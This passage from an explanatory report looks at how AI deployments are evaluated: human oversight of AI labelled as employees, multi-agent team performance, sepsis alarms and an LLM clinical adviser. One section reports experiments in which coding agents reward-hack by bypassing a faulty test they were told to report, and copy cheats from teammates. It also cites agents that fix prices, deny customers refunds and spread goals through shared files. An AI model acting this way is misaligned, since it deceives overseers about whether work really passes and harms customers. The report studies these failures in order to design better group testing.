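$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

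In this group, managers who thought they were checking a tool's work scored 0.44, while those checking ALEX-3's work scored about 0.07 lower, a drop of 16%. The share who asked for a second reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%. Managers also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and eight points more to the AI system. Describing the drafter as a human employee did not cause a similar drop in reviewing.

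In an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, described the requests for a second reviewer as passing the buck. This is a little unfair to the managers, because asking for help was often correct. The experiment paid them for requesting another review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for it if they had found most. Managers from these organisations found only 37% of the errors even with the tool label. By the experiment's measure, the AI-employee label made their decisions on when to ask roughly 17 percentage points more accurate. A second reviewer might well catch what the first one missed, but paying two people for one review raises *S*, and the second reviewer could be just as relaxed about ALEX-3 as the first.

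There are also reasons for caution about the main result. If about the same share of managers as in the survey had AI on their organisation's chart, only about 60 in each group did. The researchers did not decide which organisations put AI on their charts, so managers there may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues checked firm size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, because managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Length of service alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the human Alex had been there just as long.

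Some news coverage goes further than these results. Rogelberg presents the weaker reviewing as an effect on the whole AI-employee group and reports that the label made people 7% more worried about losing their jobs. In the March 2026 draft, the label had no significant effect on job worries. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee did tend to worry more, but this correlation could have many causes.

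The study still adds usefully to the Mario experiment because the drafts were the same under every label. ALEX-3 and the unnamed tool would have scored the same on any component test of the drafter, yet some managers checked one less well than the other. An organisation that validates an AI tool and later gives it a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart may need to measure again how well people review its work, even if the software has not changed.

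In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That would return responsibility to someone who can bear it, but the experiment did not test whether a named owner reviews more carefully. Researchers could easily test this by adding a group of managers who read, before they open the documents, that they are ALEX-3's owner.

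## More AI agents join a group of AI agents

When an AI system joins a human team, people may dislike it, skim its work or bump into it. Many organisations now also run groups made up entirely of AI agents, in which one agent might plan a program, several write parts of it and another check the result. Adding an agent to such a group does not hurt morale, and it costs little more than the extra computation. But a larger group may not do better work, and agents that behave well alone may not behave well together.

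### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on the same tasks. The first version covered 180 configurations, each of them one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The April 2026 version, which the figures below come from, covers 260. It uses six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in these arrangements:

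- **Single:** one agent does everything, step by step.
- **Independent:** three agents work in parallel without talking, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an "orchestrator" agent hands out work to three others and combines what they send back.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with each other over three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also message each other.

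More agents normally use more computation, which could improve results by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every arrangement the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per task. A team had to divide this among its members, while a single agent could use it all for its own reasoning.

The reported figures don't quite fit this description. Single agents and hybrid teams succeeded about equally often, but single agents had about five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, some of their gains may have come from the extra computation.

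The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task:

| Arrangement | Finance questions solved | Minecraft items crafted | Software faults fixed | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 35% | 57% | 52% | 7 |
| Independent | 55% | 17% | 44% | 11 |
| Centralised | 63% | 28% | 51% | 28 |
| Decentralised | 61% | 33% | 49% | 26 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% | 51% | 44 |

Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents on the finance questions. Every kind of team did worse than single agents on the crafting tasks, and independent teams did 70% worse. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse.

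Records of the agents' work suggest why. To answer a question about a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. None needs the others' results to start. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and tended to search too narrowly.

Crafting a stone wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks onto the grid, and craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team still had to exchange messages about them, which used up budget the third agent needed for planning.

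This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. Their task complexity score is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.41 for the finance questions and 0.42 for crafting, so it doesn't distinguish them. The score also partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it can't independently explain their poor results.

### What "error amplification" measures

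If one agent makes a mistake, another may build on it or catch it. Kim and colleagues call the effect on the final error rate task-level error amplification:

$$A = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

where *E* is the share of tasks that fail. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall and independent teams on 63.0%, so *A* is 1.18. The paper gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for teams.

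Kim and Liu (2026) reported much larger numbers in a Google Research post with the same title as the paper. They wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, and described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. The 17.2 figure can't mean 17.2 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already fails on more than half of them.

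The newer version of the paper keeps both figures but calls them "trace-level" amplification, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It finds that this measure has no significant effect on performance by itself once the analysis includes the other measures of coordination. The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many more mistakes an organisation should expect.

The comparison still gives some support to having somebody check the work. Centralised teams made fewer logical contradictions and left out less context than single agents, while independent teams made about as many of these mistakes as single agents did. But the independent teams were deliberately weak, and their final step did not even take a majority vote, although voting is a common reason for running several agents on one problem.

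### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. Their predictive formula makes the benefit of more agents proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236z$$

where *z* is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to the 45%.

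The pattern is clear in the coding benchmarks, where GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of software faults alone and 35% in its best teams, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 70% alone and no more than 60% in any team. The 45% rule gave the right answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and coding benchmark that the researchers checked. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks, so an agent that scored low alone by chance would tend to score higher in a team even if teamwork made no difference.

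The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. When the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark, the −0.236 term is no longer significant (its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that performance is generally higher where a single agent does well, not that teamwork has a ceiling. Single agents also did better at crafting than at finance, so the ceiling and the structure of the task predict much the same results. But a lack of room for improvement can't explain a fall from 57% to 17%, so task structure probably matters too.

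The whole formula has similar limits. It picked the best arrangement in 87% of configurations held back from the fitting, but these came from the same benchmarks as the fitting data. It explains about 37% of the variation in performance, while a much simpler formula based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. It also wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best for each of three newer models. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

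That seems the right way to use it. Current models are much stronger than those in the study and would score above 45% on many of the same tasks. But organisations give stronger models harder work, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time.

More capable models will not necessarily work better together. Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models in a game where models were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so, and found that a model's capability did not predict how well it cooperated. This may change. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models for teamwork instead of relying on the elaborate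 prompts that many agent teams now need. Until then, it is sensible to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, as Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A team of agents that does worse than a single agent mostly wastes money, and the problem shows in its score. It is more dangerous when agents in a team start breaking rules they follow when working alone, because the team's score may then go up.

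Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments after fixing the designs and predictions in writing. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were told to report a faulty test and forbidden to get around it. Any agent that got around it anyway was counted as cheating.

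The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of that total came from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The first-round cheating therefore did not require a team, and testing one agent with the full working instructions would have caught many of the cases.

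Whether an agent then cheated did depend on other agents. Teammates could open a shared record of each other's submissions, which showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. For GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

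The agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the cheat also showed the agents a method that worked, and that method stayed in the record after the cheat was rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. The reviewer would therefore have done well if tested alone, while the team still had a serious problem. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of deleting rejected work from the record.

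Warnings worked best when they came early. If an honest agent posted a warning while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% if the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

The habit of cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. The next problem had an empty record, but 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the previous one cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, so restarting the agents removed most of the effect.

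The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and did not label any code as accepted. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

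The planted cheater can't have caused most of that 11%. It had six neighbours, but 11% of the 191 agents that were not planted is about 21. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail is one cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although none of them had seen anybody cheat. Cheating doesn't always spread through a large group. On the other problem Vaid gave the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

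Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, often copied cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed their code to other models. After seeing five examples, Opus 4.7 used the stronger of two cheating strategies in 74% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it in under 1%. The ranking depends on the model version and the kind of cheating, so an organisation has to test the combination it plans to use. In the same study, code review reduced the number of cheats delivered, although separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

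### Testing the group together

Testing an agent alone can help estimate its expected damage only if the chance of a failure stays the same when other agents are present. In Vaid's experiments, that chance rose from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

A rare fault can also pass a test of single agents and still be likely to appear in a group. Suppose an agent cheats unprompted once in 1,000 sessions. A test of 100 sessions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. In a group of 256 such agents, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is

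$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 23\%$$

and the others may then copy it. So agents that have each passed alone need a further test in which they run together, with the same instructions, shared files and acceptance rules that they will have at work. It should include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Planting a fault on purpose also helps, because waiting for a rare one could take a very long time.

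The test must last long enough for effects to spread. In the networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, the agents sat on a grid, and influence could move one step per round. A planted agent could affect 6 others in the first round, then 12, 18 and 24 more, so after four rounds it could have influenced at most 60 of the other 255 agents. Cheating was still rising when the experiment stopped, so the final figure of 30% is not an upper limit.

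Repetition makes spread faster. If each of *k* neighbours independently has a chance *p* of passing on an error, an agent picks it up with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p*, the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour, is 20%, six neighbours repeating the same error raise that chance to 74%. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a model of this kind to explain how a planted error can take over a group when several agents mention it at once.

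Some failures take days to become serious. Infobae's *Agentes de caos* (2026) describes a study in which six agents ran for two weeks with real email and file access, and two of them spent nine days stuck in a conversation with each other. A one-hour test would have recorded the two agents exchanging messages, but not that they were stuck.

Other failures require more than one agent, so testing an agent alone cannot reveal them. In Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard describe AI agents that ran simulated vending machine businesses for a year. Some ran alone and cheated customers out of refunds. When four shared a market and could email each other, three formed a cartel to fix prices.

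Stopping the group may not undo what has spread. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents passed ideas and goals to each other through ordinary messages and wrote them into files, where they remained after the agents' working memory was cleared. Vaid's fresh agents mostly escaped the earlier influence, but they inherited only a set of notes. Rollback should therefore include shared files and records as well as the models. Explicit warnings about self-propagating ideas stopped the spread in *Mind Viruses*, much as early warnings helped in Vaid's teams.

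### How far laboratory groups resemble deployed ones

Vaid's agents were ordinary released models with standard coding tools, and their shared record of accepted work was much like a company's code repository. But the temptation to cheat was artificially frequent, because every task had a faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. In a company, most tests are presumably right, so most agents would have nothing to gain by cheating. The 94% estimates how readily cheating spreads under these conditions after it has appeared and been accepted, but not how often that will happen in a company.

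Laboratory groups are also unusually uniform. Vaid's teammates ran on the same model and worked on the same problem, so a cheat that helped one could help all of them. In a deployed team, one agent may write the database code while another designs the screen, and a trick from one job might be useless in the other. But deployed groups can run for months instead of a few rounds, and their shared files can keep a bad example visible throughout.

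Kim and colleagues' teams also differ from deployed ones in that most had three or four members, none had more than nine, and nobody had tuned the prompts for each model. A company that spends months adjusting its team would probably lose less to coordination. It can't avoid that loss entirely, because messages multiply as a group grows, as they do under Brooks's law.

Deployed agents may also have different owners with conflicting aims. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, inspired by behaviour seen in real use, in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each assignment was reasonable, but they could not all succeed.

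A company that owns all the agents can notice such a conflict and change the assignments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents increasingly deal with the agents of customers, suppliers and strangers, and that no single organisation's controls cover the whole system. A firm can run tests with copies of its own agents and stand-ins for the rest, but it can't fully test the group if it doesn't know which other agents are in it, or if their owners can replace them overnight.

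## A sepsis alarm installed in hospitals

A model that predicts one illness is much easier to test than a group of AI agents with several owners. Even so, hundreds of US hospitals installed a sepsis alarm before independent researchers had adequately evaluated it.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. But doctors often can't recognise sepsis while it is developing.

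Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model used penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software could alert staff when the score reached a threshold.

Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. More than half of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's software, so they had the data the model needed. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis, so hospitals also had a reason to want the model.

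### What the Michigan study found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. The share of sepsis cases caught is a separate measure that depends on the alert threshold. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model caught 843 cases (33%) and missed 1,709, even though it flagged 18% of all patients.

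The alarm would have added little for most of the 843 patients, because they received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, did not, and the alarm had the best chance of helping them.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

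The last point is fair, although a study of old records can't show that staff would have treated those patients sooner. The threshold is a weaker defence. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and already missed two-thirds of the cases. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

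### Alarms per 1,000 patients

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly leaves alone. At Michigan these were 33% and 83%. Out of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis and the model flags about 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 930, which makes about 158 false alarms. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of patients who have the illness,

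$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

which here comes to about 13%, or one alert in eight.

About five of the 23 correct alerts are for patients who would not otherwise get antibiotics in time. If each of the 181 alerts takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 30 hours to reach those five patients, or six hours per patient. That could well be worthwhile if earlier treatment saves lives, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself make an alarm useless. But this estimate assumes one check per patient, and a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can alert many times for the same patient.

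False alarms are even harder to avoid when the illness is rare. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a 2026 study of a children's model that Epic offers to hospitals. Only 189 of 166,943 emergency visits involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of these cases, and 3% of its alerts were right. It wrongly flagged only about 1.3% of visits without sepsis, but because sepsis was so rare, those roughly 2,200 false alarms far outnumbered the correct alerts. The article also reports that a child without an alert is 99% likely not to have sepsis. This is little reassurance, because a system that never gave an alert would be right in about 99.9% of visits.

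Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis. It also pointed out that after an Atlanta hospital system introduced the model, children with sepsis there received fluids significantly faster.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond less to all alarms, which doctors call alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If Michigan's staff had responded to a random 13%, the 23 correct alerts per 1,000 patients would have led to about three responses. Staff presumably choose better than at random, but this requires them to recognise which patients look ill, which the alarm was supposed to help them do.

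The number of alerts can also rise suddenly without any change to the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. After three weeks, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

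The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been right about how ill the patients were. But even correct alerts can burden an overloaded ward, and instructions written for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with a new virus. Michigan could respond quickly because nurses had a way to complain about the alerts and somebody had the authority to turn them off.

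A hospital can also suppress repeat alerts for a few hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis in a patient whom doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the Michigan study, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

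Dutta and colleagues describe a later study by Kamran and colleagues that tested this directly. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began.

In a study of nine hospitals, the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish when most patients are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published evaluations.

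A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's results, even for identical software. It needs local validation, which means measuring the model's accuracy on its own patients.

### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It uses an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

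In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. The old version, which ran in the background without alerting anyone, did worse at every site.

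The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Rounded figures per 1,000 encounters, worked out from their results and from the 2021 study, look like this:

| | Old model, Michigan | New model, Michigan | New model, MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 70 | 41 | 18 |
| Cases flagged | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| Cases missed | 47 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 158 | 163 | 39 |

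At Michigan, the new model produces about as many alerts as the old one did, and still only about one in eight is right. But it catches 60% of the cases instead of 33%. Some of this improvement may come from the two studies defining sepsis differently.

The threshold score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The new model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases for this reason, so the real share of cases the alarm catches in time is lower than 60%.

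For the cases it caught, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. This is a clear improvement on the original model, but the study did not measure whether patients did better.

In April 2026, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported on a meta-analysis that found a pooled AUC of only 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a good reason not to apply the figure to the new version. However, in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the new one, so the older results remain relevant to many patients.

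### A system associated with fewer deaths

Accuracy is only useful if it leads to better treatment. The best-known evidence that a sepsis alarm can improve treatment comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on its use at five hospitals.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences between patients (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, so the two figures imply a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%.

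*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes this as evidence that an AI alert can meaningfully affect patients' outcomes. The study compared alerts that staff acted on quickly with alerts that they did not, and every patient had TREWS. The comparison therefore shows that a fast response went with fewer deaths, but not how many patients would have died without the system. Response speed was also not randomly assigned. A ward with enough nurses may answer alerts sooner and also give better care generally, which would make TREWS look more effective than it is. If staff respond fastest to the sickest patients, TREWS would look less effective than it is.

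The Epic model also has a favourable outcome study, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues that Dutta and colleagues cite. The odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. However, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are paying more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived.

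The way hospitals introduced TREWS may have helped. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which draws on interviews with 20 clinicians, describes a 285-bed hospital where the system ran in the emergency department for five months before it reached the other medical and surgical units. TREWS replaced an older pop-up alert that followed simple rules, so staff had already worked with an alarm.

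In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, which Medical Device Network identifies as part of the TREWS platform. In the validation study that the FDA (2026) published with its decision, the device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, but only 11.7% of its individual flags were right. The company had planned to show with 95% confidence that the device flags more than 80% of sepsis cases. It failed to do so, but the FDA cleared the device on the evidence as a whole.

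Even a system with encouraging results produces far more false flags than correct ones. About 19% of the patients flagged had sepsis, a higher share than with the original Epic model at Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common in the FDA study. TREWS may have done better because it is more accurate, because staff had a workable way to respond, or both. The evidence doesn't separate these explanations.

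### What a silent trial can detect

The Mass General Brigham hospital system in Massachusetts ran Epic's revised model silently at nine hospitals before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues first matched the model's inputs to the names used for them in the local records and trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters. From March to August 2024, the model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, using live data. The record system stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. The researchers later used test results, diagnoses and treatment times to work out who had developed sepsis and when, and compared this with the stored scores.

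The stored scores showed how much work the alarm would create. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of 198,494 encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. It would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about one flag in nine would have been correct. A manager can use these numbers to decide who would check the flagged patients, and can try other thresholds on the same scores without affecting anyone's care.

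The researchers also calculated accuracy for each week to check for drift, a change in accuracy over time. They found none, but a trial of less than six months can't rule out later changes like the one at the start of the pandemic.

The share of flags that were right depended heavily on how sepsis was defined. It was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the definition US agencies use for hospital quality reporting, and 5.9% under the one they use for disease surveillance. The model's scores were the same in all three cases, so a hospital should choose its definition before the trial starts. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

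Silent trials are good for finding problems with data. A stored record may contain a blood test result that was not available when the model had to make its prediction, whereas a silent trial runs the model on live data, so it can use only what has already arrived. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting a kidney blockage in infants that became less accurate in a silent trial. The infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the data format all differed from the model's earlier data. Joshi and colleagues point out that comparing the two groups of patients beforehand could have revealed the problem more cheaply.

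Seven National Health Service trusts in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to configure an AI system that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 13,802 X-rays over two months and compared three settings. They chose one that would have marked 22% of the X-rays as urgent. The most sensitive setting would have marked 38%, or about 2,250 more X-rays, including an estimated two additional cancers.

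Two months was too short to find out which patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did and measured sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. A radiologist had reported an abnormality in every one of these older cases, so the 96% sensitivity at the chosen setting does not measure how well the system detects cancers that radiologists overlook.

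The trials in Boston and Manchester differed in length, in how they established who was ill, and in whether they checked for drift. Such differences are common. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development and included only 18, which covered five types of study, including silent trials. They found that researchers have not agreed on what this stage should involve, and that evidence from live use is limited and comes mostly from wealthy countries and from radiology. Hospitals have probably run many more silent trials than the review found, since it did not systematically search outside peer-reviewed journals, but other hospitals can't learn much from unpublished trials.

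### What it cannot detect

After a silent trial, a hospital doesn't know how often nurses would ignore the alarm, whether doctors would give unnecessary antibiotics, or whether they would stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert. The Manchester trial could not measure how much longer the other patients would wait if a fifth of the X-rays were moved ahead of theirs.

Even the accuracy figures can change once staff can see the alerts. If a correct alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. An alert can also help to create the case it predicted, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff order cultures and give antibiotics, and the alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new Epic model's accuracy in their 2026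 study, where alerts were live, although the overall rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the model was introduced.

They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care. A silent trial is much easier to arrange before the first installation than after several years of use.

To learn how staff respond, a hospital has to show the alerts to some of them and compare their results with those of colleagues who don't see them. Few studies do this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alarms measured clinical outcomes in real use. In one of the three, a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard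 care.

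## An AI adviser introduced in stages in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice made this kind of comparison for an AI adviser called AI Consult. The tool uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to check what clinicians write in a patient's record during a visit. At first, clinicians had to ask for its advice. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background, gave it to a random half of its clinicians, and later took part in a trial designed to measure whether patients did better.

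Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers. After three years of training and a one-year internship, these officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda already had software that reminded them of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year of the software's introduction, guideline adherence had risen from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, but the reminders covered only a small part of what clinical officers treat.

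### Advice on request

The first version of AI Consult arrived in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button in the record and chose what kind of feedback they wanted. Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases, scoring each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave a 5 to 64 responses, a 4 to 21 and a 3 to 14, and couldn't score the remaining one because the record contained too little information. They found no unsafe advice.

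A larger review of the same version did find potentially harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found such advice in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, only about one in 3,000 audits of 99 responses would find no harmful advice, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a clean audit.

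The panel probably used a stricter standard. It had major concerns about 37 responses, but 10 of these came from a single reviewer, and a later check found that many were matters of judgement. In most of them, the AI had failed to object to an existing error, such as a wrong treatment in the clinician's notes, rather than introducing a new one. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. As with the definition of sepsis, an organisation should decide what counts as unsafe before anyone starts reviewing responses.

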